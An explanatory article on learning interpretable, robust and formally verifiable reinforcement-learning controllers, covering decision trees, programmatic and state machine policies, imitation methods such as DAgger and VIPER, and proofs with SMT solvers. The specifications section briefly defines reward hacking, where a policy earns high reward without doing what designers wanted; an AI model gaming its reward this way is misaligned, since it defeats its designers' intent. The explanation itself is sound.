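# Interpretable, robust and formally verifiable controllers for reinforcement learning

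## What is a controller in reinforcement learning, and why ask for these three properties?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, called the reward, that grades the result. Training adjusts the program to make the total reward as large as possible. The result is a controller, more often called a policy, which is the rule that picks an action based on what the agent (a robot, a car, a game player) observes. This rule is usually a neural network. Such a network may perform very well, but its makers may be unable to explain why it acted as it did or to rule out that it will one day do something dangerous. Since about 2018, some researchers have looked for controllers in other forms, such as decision trees, short programs and state machines. They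 hope that people can read these controllers, that the controllers keep working when conditions change, and that it is possible to prove things about their behaviour.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

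For example, a robot might carry parcels along a corridor of ten cells. It loads a parcel at cell 1, drops it at cell 10 and drives back for the next. Its state is its cell number and whether it is carrying a parcel, and its actions are left and right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. The robot loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for each completed round trip.

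A good policy for this robot fits on one line: go right when loaded, left when empty. Running a policy from a starting state produces a rollout, which is the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards. The cumulative reward is the sum of those rewards. Here a round trip takes 18 successful moves, and each takes 1/0.9 steps on average, so the average trip lasts 20 steps and earns 50 − 20 = 30 points. Learning algorithms look for the policy with the highest average cumulative reward. If a task has no natural end, they usually multiply a reward i steps ahead by γ^i, with γ below one, to keep the sum finite.

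Real robots seldom have access to the full state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, use this model and define a policy as a function from the whole history of observations and actions to the next action. A policy may need this history. Suppose the parcel robot has no load sensor, and its only sensor reports "left end", "right end" or "corridor". Halfway along, the observation is the same on both legs of the trip but the correct action differs, so no fixed rule that uses only the current observation can work. The robot needs just one bit of memory to record which end it touched last. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, write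 a policy with memory as a function that takes an observation and a memory state and returns an action and a new memory state. In their state machine policies, the memory is a small set of modes. The parcel robot would need two, one for each direction.

### The closed loop

A controller and its environment form a closed loop because each action changes the state, and therefore what the controller observes next. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) contrasts this with open-loop control, where the policy issues actions without access to the state.

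In a closed loop, one error can lead to others. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the classic account of this for a controller that learns by copying an expert. Suppose the controller errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number over T steps would be Tε. But one mistake can take the controller somewhere the expert never went, where the training data offer no guidance, and it may then err at every remaining step. Since the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and be followed by up to T more, the expected number can reach about T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that means 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. This is a worst case, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with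 the square of T.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make matters worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed problems in which the imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the environment damps out disturbances on its own. The result applies to smooth, deterministic imitators that learn only from recorded demonstrations and have no model of the dynamics. In the proof, the data fit two different systems, and any policy that copies the expert well destabilises one of them. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid this exponential growth.

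This limits what one can learn by testing decisions one at a time. A heading error of one degree looks harmless at any one moment, but if it goes uncorrected for ten metres, the robot ends up 17 centimetres off course, perhaps hitting a wall. The same applies to formal checks. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that a policy can be locally robust at every time step and still violate safety over a long run.

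### Why neural policies resist reading and proof

A neural network passes an observation through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. It has a great many weights, and none of them has a meaning that a person could name. The neural driver that Verma and colleagues trained for TORCS, a car-racing simulator, had three layers of 600 units and some smaller layers. If those three layers are fully connected, there are 720,000 weights between them alone. By imitating this network, the researchers obtained a three-line program for acceleration that uses two of the car's 29 sensors.

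Networks are hard to verify for a different reason. A common type of unit outputs its sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so n such units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of these two regimes, and the network may compute a different linear function in each combination. A verifier has to account for every input in a region, which can involve a very large number of combinations. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. In 2018 Verma and colleagues judged that their own network could not be verified, because Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time, had been tested only on networks up to 300 units wide. Verifiers have improved since then, but most of the tools that Marzari and colleagues list still examine one decision at a time. A proof about the closed loop has to cover many decisions and the environment's response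 to each.

### Interpretable, robust, verified

A controller is interpretable to the extent that a person can follow how it gets from observation to action. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) takes "simulatability" as the common core, which covers both how hard it is to work out the action for a given state by hand and how hard it is to read the whole policy. A big decision tree can be hard to read as a whole even though each action is easy to work out, since a single decision follows just one path through the tree. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates policies that are understandable by their own form from readable surrogates that imitate an opaque policy. If the opaque policy still chooses the actions, the surrogate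 explains it only as far as the imitation is faithful.

A robust controller keeps working when conditions differ from those in training, for example on another floor, with a faulty sensor or in a longer corridor. In TORCS, the neural driver lapped faster than the program on both training tracks but crashed on all four unfamiliar ones, which the program completed. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses a narrower definition, in which a policy is robust at a state if its action stays the same under any sufficiently small shift of that state.

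A controller is verified if someone has proved that the closed loop satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the controller must or must never do. Such a proof can cover infinitely many starting states, which testing cannot. It holds only for that specification and for a mathematical model of the environment.

A controller can easily have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so that it needs 1 metre to stop. The rule "drive on, and brake when an obstacle is within half a metre" is easy to read, but a robot that follows it crashes. Raising the threshold to 1.2 metres provably prevents the crash if the obstacle stands still and the robot starts further away than that. With twenty sensor readings a second, the robot covers at most 10 centimetres between readings, so it begins to brake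 at least 1.1 metres away and stops with at least 10 centimetres to spare. If the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well, the robot needs 2 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. The proof is still correct for a dry floor, but it doesn't cover this case.

A controller can also be verified but unreadable. For example, a computer could prove the safety of a braking controller in the form of a tree with 50,000 leaves, which is too large for anyone to read. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for the Atari game Pong is a milder case. It has 769 nodes and plays perfectly, and software needed under three seconds per state to compute how far the state may shift before the action changes, but few people would learn much from reading it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start from this problem that trees extracted from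 networks are explicit in form but often too large to understand. A neural network that brakes well on a thousand different floors may be robust for practical purposes even if no one has proved that it is and no one can read it.

### Specifications and the programs that check them

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to increase its average reward, a number that scores each run. Proving that the controller behaves correctly requires a specification, which each run either satisfies or violates. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep visiting both offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and go to the break room at least once. Requirements about order and repetition are hard to write as rewards, and a badly chosen reward can lead to reward hacking, where a policy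 earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

One can build a reward out of a specification. Inala and colleagues describe safety by a function φ_S that is positive in unsafe states, and the goal by a function φ_G that is positive away from the goal. A run through states x₀ to x_N then scores

R = −max(0, φ_G(x_N)) − Σₙ max(0, φ_S(xₙ)).

A run gets the best possible score, zero, if and only if it ends at the goal and is safe at every step. But the average score over sampled runs can be high even if the controller does badly from a rare starting state.

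Bastani and colleagues found this gap twice. Their 31-node tree for a toy version of Pong earned the maximum reward in tests, averaged over 50 rollouts. A solver still found a concrete failure, called a counterexample, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and may miss. The researchers traced the failure to a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, added a node to correct it, and then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The second case was cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole. The tree and the original network both earned full reward, but neither was stable in the sense of settling at the upright position, because the reward depended only on keeping the pole from dropping below a certain height.

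Z3, used in the Pong case, is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. It decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true for some values of its variables. To check a controller, one writes a formula that describes a failure: the starting state is allowed, every action follows the controller's rule, every next state follows the model, and something forbidden happens. Any values that make the formula true are a counterexample, and if none exist, the property holds. In the braking robot example, if d is the distance at which braking begins, the robot crashes when d < 1. The half-metre rule permits d = 0.5, which satisfies this inequality. The 1.2-metre rule guarantees d ≥ 1.1, so there is no solution.

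A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property is false of the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "don't know" is sound. Many verifiers for neural networks give up completeness for speed by computing outer bounds on the network's possible outputs. If these bounds exclude every forbidden action, the property holds. If they don't, the property may still hold, because the bounds may be too loose. Splitting the inputs into smaller regions tightens the bounds, but the computation required can grow exponentially. Falsification is weaker than verification because it only searches for counterexamples, and failing to find one does not prove that the property holds.

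### Where the idea came from

Controllers with a small explicit memory go back to at least the late 1990s. The present line of work began in 2018, when Verma and colleagues proposed policies written in a restricted programming language, mainly for readability, and Bastani and colleagues turned to decision trees because they are easier to verify. A 2019 thesis abstract, *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis*, had both aims in its title. Inala and colleagues added state machine policies in 2020 for robustness. They wanted a car trained to leave a few tight parking spots to manage tighter ones, which take more back-and-forth moves than any in its training. A 2022 book chapter by Bastani, Inala and Solar-Lezama argued for programmatic policies on all three grounds. Work on learning such policies continues, but restricted languages remain a difficulty.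 *DiPRL* (2026), a method for learning programs, may produce a readable but suboptimal program when the best strategy needs a construct, such as a loop, that its language lacks.

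## How are decision trees and short programs learned as controllers?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural policy by gradient descent. The network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so an algorithm can estimate how a small change in each weight would affect the average reward, then shift all the weights in the direction that raises it. This doesn't work for the structure of a program, because there is no halfway point between a test on the speed sensor and a test on the position sensor, or between one branch and two. The numbers in a program can also be hard to train this way. Suppose a braking rule with a threshold of 1.2 metres is applied to obstacles at 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 metres. Raising the threshold to 1.3 metres changes none of the three actions, while raising it to 1.5 changes the action for the farthest obstacle. The actions therefore have zero slope with respect to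 the threshold, except at the jumps, where the slope is undefined.

Random search is practical only for tiny programs. A full decision tree of depth three has seven tests. With 29 sensors to choose from, there are about 17 billion ways to assign sensors to those tests, not counting the choice of thresholds, and scoring each candidate takes at least one complete run. Bastani and colleagues instead tried learning trees directly with fitted Q iteration, which retrains a tree policy at every step of reinforcement learning. On cart-pole, this method scored 104.3 out of a possible 200 after 200,000 runs.

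Most methods therefore learn the program indirectly. They train a neural policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, treat it as an oracle, and fit a program to its choices. Because the oracle can label any state with an action, fitting the program is a supervised learning problem, for which good algorithms exist. CART, the usual algorithm for trees, needs neither a gradient nor a simulator. It tries every feature and threshold, keeps the split that best separates the actions, and repeats the process on each side of the split.

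### Behavioural cloning and DAgger

The simplest version is behavioural cloning: record the oracle's runs and fit a program to them. Its weakness is the drift described earlier, which can make the expected number of mistakes grow with the square of the run's length. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed as a remedy, collects data in the states that the learner itself reaches:

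1. Run the oracle and record each state together with the oracle's action.
2. Fit a controller to these data.
3. Run that controller. For every state it visits, record the action that the oracle would have taken there.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, fit a new controller to the whole set, and go back to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the controller that does best in validation.

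If the first controller drifts to the edge of the road, the second dataset includes states there and the actions the oracle would take to return. Step 3 would be tedious for a human expert, who would have to label thousands of unusual situations, but a neural oracle can label them with very little computation.

Let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π over T steps, and let π* be the oracle. Ross and colleagues proved that after roughly uT rounds, at least one of the controllers satisfies

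J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1).

Here ε is the average error of the best available controller on all the states collected, and u is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the oracle takes over immediately afterwards. The value of u depends on the task. If the parcel robot goes the wrong way once, it loses about two steps, however long its shift. If there were an open stairwell next to the corridor, a wrong turn could make it miss every remaining trip. In that case u grows in proportion to T, and the bound is no better than the one for behavioural cloning.

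### Q-DAgger and VIPER

DAgger, at least in its basic form, counts every disagreement with the oracle as equally bad. In Pong this makes little sense, because the paddle can wander while the ball is far away, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. Bastani and colleagues pointed out that many neural oracles come with an estimate of these stakes. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the oracle from then on. V(s) is the same quantity when the oracle also picks the first action. The loss of a controller π in state s is then

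ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)),

which is the reward thrown away by letting π choose one action instead of the oracle. It is zero where the two agree.

If one adds up this loss over a run of π, the expected sum is exactly the gap in performance:

E[Σₜ ℓ(sₜ, π)] = J(π) − J(π*).

The proof sums the losses over all steps. Q(sₜ, π(sₜ)) is, on average, the reward at step t plus V(sₜ₊₁), so the loss at step t is V(sₜ) minus the reward minus V(sₜ₊₁). In the sum, each V after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total loss is V(s₀), the oracle's expected total, minus the rewards that π collected.

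A count of disagreements has no such property, and Bastani and colleagues built a small MDP to show how misleading it can be. The MDP's size is adjustable, and the numbers here are for one choice of size. The agent starts at cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered from −99 to 99 and has 300 steps. Going down at cell −98 leads to a reward of 300 points. Reaching the right-hand end, cell 99, earns 299.5 points, and reaching the left-hand end earns nothing. Under the best policy, the agent walks left to cell −98 and goes down.

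A policy that always goes left makes 100 moves before the run ends and agrees with the oracle on 99 of them, but it walks past the prize and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees with the oracle only once, at cell 99, where no other move is possible, yet it earns 299.5 points.

The loss ranks the two policies correctly. Steps to the right incur no loss until the step from cell 98 to cell 99, which loses half a point. Before then, an oracle taking over would still have time to walk back and collect the 300 points. The left policy incurs no loss until cell −98, where it loses all 300 points. For both policies, the losses sum to the gap in total reward, as the identity requires.

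This loss is awkward to minimise directly, so Bastani and colleagues replaced it with an upper bound. Their algorithm, Q-DAgger, runs DAgger but multiplies each disagreement by a weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the cost of the worst possible action in that state. They proved that, with high probability and after enough rounds, one of the resulting controllers satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε + Õ(1).

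The factor u no longer appears in the bound, but part of its effect remains, because ε now includes the weights and a mistake in a critical state makes it larger. Harmless mistakes no longer count as much as serious ones. If a controller is accurate in critical states, its bound grows in proportion to T, while DAgger's bound for the same task may grow with T².

VIPER, the version for decision trees, follows DAgger's loop, but before training each tree it resamples the accumulated data, choosing each state with probability proportional to w(s). A state where the worst action would lose 20 points is ten times as likely to be drawn as one where it would lose 2, so CART, which doesn't use rewards, fits the important states more closely. The theorem doesn't cover this step because it requires a convex loss, which trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic. If the oracle has action probabilities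 but no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead. With two actions, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a weight of about 4.6, and equal probabilities give zero.

The weight is cruder than the loss it replaces, and it helps only where some states are more dangerous than others. In the corridor, an impossible move, such as going down at an ordinary cell, ends the run with zero points. The worst action therefore loses 300 points at almost every cell, so those cells get equal weights and the weighted count again favours the left policy.

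Bastani and colleagues ran VIPER on Pong for 80 rounds of 10 games each, using positions and speeds extracted from the screen. They also trained trees of various depths with plain DAgger and noted the smallest tree that reached each score. For a perfect score of 21, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459. Raising the score from 20 to 21 therefore made VIPER's tree about six times as large, and so harder to read.

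| Task | Nodes in VIPER's tree | Reward of the tree | Reward of the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the highest possible. Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is harder because its actions are continuous forces on several joints. The half-cheetah tree reached 96% of the network's reward but is far too large to read.

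### Programs that switch between PID controllers

A tree that outputs a fixed action at each leaf needs many leaves to imitate smooth steering. Verma and colleagues instead put a small formula at each leaf. They used the PID controller, which engineers have long used to hold a quantity at a target, as a thermostat or a cruise control does. It adds up three terms: one proportional to the current error (P), one to the sum of recent errors (I), and one to the latest change (D). Their grammar, slightly simplified, permits these programs:

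```
E ::= C  |  if B then E else E
C ::= c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
B ::= c0 + c1*h1 + ... + cm*hm > 0  |  B and B  |  B or B
```

E is a whole program, C is a PID controller, B is a condition, and h1 to hm are the latest sensor readings. The c's are numbers that the algorithm has to find. A restriction like this on the form of a program is called a "sketch". Someone has to write the sketch, and that person already has a good idea of what the solution looks like.

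The short acceleration program for TORCS mentioned earlier came out of this grammar. It applies 3.97·P + 0.01·I + 48.79·D to the engine speed, with a target of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. If the engine speed has stood at 0.42 for the last five steps and the car is in the centre of the track, the error is 0.02. P then contributes 0.079, I contributes 0.001 and D contributes nothing, so the command is 0.08 and the car speeds up gently. Off the centre line, the error is −0.02, the command is −0.08, and the car eases off. The D term damps sudden changes. If the reading has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, for example, it subtracts 0.49 from the command.

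The algorithm that found this program, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), begins with a neural oracle and a recording of one lap. It enumerates templates, which are programs with blanks in place of the numbers, starting with short ones. It then fills the blanks to match the oracle's actions, using Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of which settings work well to choose the next one to try. NDPS races the programs that match best and starts its search from the one with the highest reward.

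NDPS then runs a local search. It drives a lap with the current program and adds the observations from that lap to its data, along with the oracle's action for each, as in DAgger. Next, it enumerates programs with a similar structure, fits their numerical parameters, and moves to the program whose actions are closest to the oracle's. It stops when the reward no longer improves. If two programs' lap times differ by less than a second, it chooses the one with fewer if-statements.

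Verma and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing it. Without the oracle, the search found a program that took 2:07 for a lap of the easier track, against 1:02 for the full method, and found nothing within twelve hours for the harder one. Without the data from the program's own laps, or without the sketch, it found no program that could finish a lap on either track. The if-statements mattered much less. A single PID controller for each action was 0.04 seconds slower on the easier track and six seconds slower on the harder one, where the full program took 2:39. Most of the skill therefore came from the PID formula that the researchers supplied. The neural oracle was faster than any of these programs, at 54 seconds and 1:50.

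### When the program cannot express what the oracle does

On the harder track, the program needed 45% more time than the oracle network it imitated. Some of that extra time may come from an imperfect search, but some is unavoidable if no program in the language can do what the oracle does. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) calls this the representation gap. The gap also appears in DAgger's bound, where ε is large if even the best program often disagrees with the oracle, and more data will not reduce ε.

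A student can fall short of its teacher, and the best policy for a limited student may also look nothing like the teacher's. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) introduces a task, PotholeWorld, designed to show this. A car travels 50 units along a three-lane road and observes only its position. Lane 1 gives 0.9 points per unit. Lanes 2 and 3 give 1 point per unit but contain about 33 potholes in total, each of which subtracts 5 points. An unrestricted expert remembers where every pothole is and weaves between lanes 2 and 3 for nearly 50 points. A small tree cannot store that many positions, so it should stay in lane 1 and collect 45 points. If it stayed in lane 2, it would hit about half the potholes and finish around −33. But the expert hardly ever uses lane 1, so a tree that imitates it has no examples of staying there.

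One answer is to change the teacher as the student learns. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm called PROPEL that alternates between two steps. Given the current program π, it first trains a neural network f as a small correction to it, so that the car follows

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s),

with λ below one. Gradient descent works here because only f changes and π stays fixed. PROPEL then uses DAgger to fit a new program to h, and the cycle begins again. The teacher in each round is the student's own policy with a modest improvement, so the student has a better chance of following it. In mathematical terms this is a form of mirror descent, in which one takes a gradient step in a large space (all policies) and projects the result back onto a smaller one (programs).

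The researchers proved that the average cost over n rounds exceeds that of the best program by at most the order of σ√(1/n + ε) + β, where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β their bias, and ε the error in fitting each program. Fitting errors therefore do not accumulate from round to round. The proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, which is a strong assumption for a racing car.

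They also ran PROPEL on five TORCS tracks with 25 random seeds each. The table gives the median lap time for three of the tracks and the share of seeds that ended in a crash. DDPG is the deep reinforcement learning algorithm that trained the neural policies.

| Controller | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written PID | 313 s, 0% | 244 s, 0% | 403 s, 0% |
| Neural policy (DDPG) | 79 s, 24% | 101 s, 40% | no median, 92% |
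| NDPS | 108 s, 24% | 163 s, 40% | no median, 92% |
| VIPER | 84 s, 24% | 111 s, 40% | no median, 92% |
| PROPEL with programs | 94 s, 4% | 147 s, 12% | 257 s, 16% |
| PROPEL with trees | 78 s, 4% | 110 s, 16% | 236 s, 36% |

NDPS and VIPER crash exactly as often as the neural policy, because each copies a fixed oracle, including its failures. PROPEL crashes far less, and its programs are faster than those of NDPS on every track. But the comparison is not quite even, because PROPEL started from the hand-written controller in the first row, which is very slow and never crashes. When Verma and colleagues started it from a DDPG network instead, it too failed on several tracks. Some of its reliability must therefore come from the safe starting point, which the imitation methods did not have.

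### Learning without an oracle

The other way to avoid the gap is to do without a teacher. Topin and colleagues trained a tree directly with ordinary deep reinforcement learning by changing the environment instead of the algorithm. In an Iterative Bounding MDP, the agent sees only a lower and an upper bound for each feature of the state, which at first are as wide as possible. Besides taking normal actions, it can test whether a feature is above a given value. Each test tightens one of the bounds and incurs a small penalty. When the agent takes a normal action, the environment advances one step and the bounds reset.

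In the braking robot example, obstacles are up to 10 metres away, so the agent starts with the range 0 to 10. It tests whether the distance is more than 5 metres, then 2.5, then 1.25. It drives on as soon as the answer is "yes" and brakes after three "no" answers. This is a decision tree with three tests and four leaves. Any policy whose only input is the current bounds on the distance also forms a decision tree, because its next step depends only on the answers so far. One can therefore train a neural network to choose the tests and actions, then write out the tree by following both answers to every test. The tree reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, so no separate imitation step is needed.

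Standard algorithms need one change because the agent loses all its information about the state after every normal action. Its next observation therefore doesn't indicate how good the new state is, and the agent could not learn which actions lead to reward later. Topin and colleagues added a second network that takes the full state as input and estimates its value during training. The policy never uses this network, so the tree remains valid.

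In PotholeWorld, the best version of this method averaged 49.2 points with trees about ten levels deep, while VIPER averaged 46.3 with trees of six to nine levels. Another version learned trees of about one level that used lane 1 and earned 45.4. On a task about making items in the right order, both approaches found the best solution, but the directly trained trees had about four levels and VIPER's had six. The penalty on tests discourages unnecessary ones, whereas VIPER copies its expert, including any quirks. These are all small problems, and PotholeWorld has only one feature.

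Trees also have no loops, a limitation that better training can't remove. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a language with "while" and "repeat" for Karel, a simple robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Its method, LEAPS, uses only rewards and has two stages.

In the first stage, it generates 50,000 random programs and uses 35,000 of them to train two networks. One turns a program into a list of numbers, and the other turns the list back into a program. Two further training objectives push programs that behave alike towards similar numbers, even if their text differs, as with "move, move" and "repeat twice: move". Programs with similar numbers therefore tend to do similar things, which restores some of the smoothness that programs lack.

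The second stage searches this map for a program that solves a given task, using the same map for every task. LEAPS draws a batch of points, decodes each into a program, runs the programs, and draws the next batch around the points whose programs received the most reward. This procedure, the cross-entropy method, needs no gradient.

On a task that requires climbing a staircase of any length, LEAPS scored a perfect 1.00 and VIPER 0.02. A short loop solves the task, but VIPER's decision trees cannot express loops. LEAPS also scored higher on four of the other five tasks, though on one of them it scored only 0.18 to VIPER's zero. VIPER did better on Harvester, where the robot must collect a marker from every cell, scoring 0.51 to LEAPS's 0.45. The researchers' hand-written program for Harvester was longer and more complicated than most of the random programs in the training set. LEAPS finds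 programs that resemble those it trained on, so it usually cannot solve tasks that need more complex ones.

### Controllers written by language models

LEAPS had to learn what a sensible program looks like from random samples, whereas a large language model has already been trained on a great deal of code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists several systems that use this knowledge, beginning with Code as Policies (2023), which writes Python programs for robots out of ready-made movements. One of the more recent, LLM-GS, uses a language model to guide the search for a program in a restricted language, though getting the model to keep to that language is still difficult. Other systems drop the restriction. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) describes a method that also gives the model images of a controller's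 behavior, which the model uses to identify what went wrong. The method performed about as well as PPO, a widely used algorithm for training neural policies, on two standard control tasks, and it didn't require anyone to design a language first.

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write Python controllers for LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft must touch down gently on a pad. The method keeps a population of ten programs, scores each over ten landings, and has the model rewrite and combine the better ones. The results depended heavily on how much information the model was given about failures. With about 45 calls to the model, two strategies that provided little more than scores averaged 9 and 6 points. A third, which added statistics on each program's landings, descriptions of how it failed and some hints about the task, averaged 67. With about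 200 calls, the third strategy produced a 59-line program that averaged 144 points and landed successfully 70% of the time. PPO, after a similar number of steps in the simulator, averaged 214 points and succeeded 60% of the time.

The higher success rate is weak evidence. If it comes from the same ten landings that the method uses for scoring, the difference is a single landing. The 144 points are also reported without any measure of spread. The gain in readability is more convincing. The program divides the descent into three stages by height. It fires the main engine if the craft falls faster than 1.0 in the top stage, 0.5 in the middle stage and 0.2 close to the ground, and it corrects tilt and sideways drift between firings. An engineer who finds the landings too hard can see which number to change. PPO's network for the same task has about 10,000 weights.

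More recent results are much stronger. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a Python controller for an Atari game, is shown what happened when the controller played one episode, and revises the program, for up to 20 episodes. Six games together took 120 calls to the model and 487,000 tokens. In three of the six games, the controllers beat a PPO network trained for 20 million steps, and they lost to it in the other three. Pong was one of the losses, but its controller still scored +18 out of 21 and was found after 7 calls and 25,312 steps. The finished program no longer needs the language model, so it can pick an action in 11.4 microseconds, compared with 76.5 for the PPO network and 1.29 seconds for a language model that chooses every move itself.

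The decisive revision in Pong shows how readable a program can be. The earlier program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The new one aims for where the ball will be in five time steps, calculated as its height plus five times its vertical speed, and tolerates an error of 4 pixels instead of 8. This change raised the score from −8 to +18. VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20 in the same game. Its trees compare one feature at a time with a constant, so they can only approximate a rule about the sum of two features with many small tests, while Python can express the rule in one line of arithmetic.

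For simulated robots with continuous movements, Ahmed and colleagues split the work between a language model and a random search, an approach similar to the templates of NDPS. The language model writes a list of features, such as joint angles or a sine wave that sets the rhythm of a gait, and the random search finds the numbers that turn these features into forces. These controllers did better on nine of ten such tasks than methods that have a language model write a simulator and then plan with it.

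These methods have no oracle and therefore no representation gap, but they also have no guarantee comparable to DAgger's. The language model's revisions often make the controller worse. Over 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best controller found so far in the same run. The method therefore keeps the best program, and the published scores are those of the best single episode in each run, which overstates the performance of a controller whose results vary. The small number of game steps also excludes what the language model had already learned about Pong or lunar landers from its training text. Guo and colleagues warn that performance could drop on tasks that such a model has not encountered. They also argue that engineers could formally verify a program like theirs, but they did not try to prove anything about it.

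## How are state machine controllers learned?

In the lunar-lander program, the craft's height determines the stage of the descent, so the program needs no memory. Other tasks repeat a manoeuvre an unknown number of times, and it helps if the controller tracks which part of the manoeuvre it is carrying out. A state machine policy does this with a few modes. Most early programmatic policies, such as decision trees, had no memory, and *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) notes that policies with memory can be harder to learn.

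### Modes, actions and switches

Inala and colleagues define a state machine policy as a tuple ⟨M, H, G, mₛ, mₑ⟩. M is a finite set of modes. For each mode m, H contains an action function H_m that maps the current observation to an action. For each ordered pair of modes, G contains a switching condition G(m→m′) that maps the current observation to a number. The policy begins in the start mode mₛ and stops when it reaches the end mode mₑ.

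At each time step, the policy takes the action H_m(o), where m is the current mode and o the observation. It then evaluates all switching conditions that lead out of m. If all are negative, the mode stays the same. Otherwise, the policy moves to the mode whose condition has the largest value, breaking ties by a fixed ordering of the modes. The controller is therefore deterministic, even when several switches are possible.

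A grammar limits what the action functions (A) and the switching conditions (B) can look like. A typical one is:

```
A ::= c  |  c0 * (o[i] - c1)
B ::= o[i] <= c  |  o[i] >= c  |  B and B  |  B or B
```

Here o[i] is one component of the observation, and the c's are numbers to learn. An action is either constant or proportional to the difference between one reading and a target, like the P term of a PID controller. Taking the margin by which an inequality holds turns it into a numerical condition. For example, "distance ≤ 0.31" becomes 0.31 minus the distance, which is zero or more exactly when the inequality is true.

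### Leaving a tight parking spot

The main example of Inala and colleagues is a car that stands between two stationary cars and must reach the next lane without touching either. The actions are a speed and a steering angle in radians, where positive angles steer left. The learned policy uses the distance to the car in front (d_f), the distance to the car behind (d_b), the sideways position x and the heading θ. Besides the start and end modes, it has three modes:

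| Mode | Speed | Steering | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁: forward, left | 2.4 | 0.35 | to m₂ if d_f ≤ 0.31; to m₃ if x ≤ −1.13 |
| m₂: backward, right | −2.0 | −0.09 | to m₁ if d_b ≤ 0.33 |
| m₃: forward, right | 1.6 | −0.35 | to the end if θ ≤ 1.58 |

The policy switches immediately from the start mode to m₁, in which the car drives forward with its wheels about 20 degrees to the left until it is 0.31 metres from the car in front. In m₂ it backs up with its wheels about 5 degrees to the right until it is 0.33 metres from the car behind, then returns to m₁. Reversing with the wheels to the right also turns the nose left, so the car points further out of the gap after each move.

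Once x falls to −1.13, the car has moved far enough sideways to leave, and the policy switches to m₃, which steers right to straighten the car. The lane runs in the direction π/2, or about 1.571 radians, so the policy ends when the car is within about half a degree of parallel to it.

Both switches out of m₁ may be possible at once. If d_f is 0.30 and x is −1.20, the margins are 0.01 and 0.07, so the policy switches to m₃ and the car doesn't back up again.

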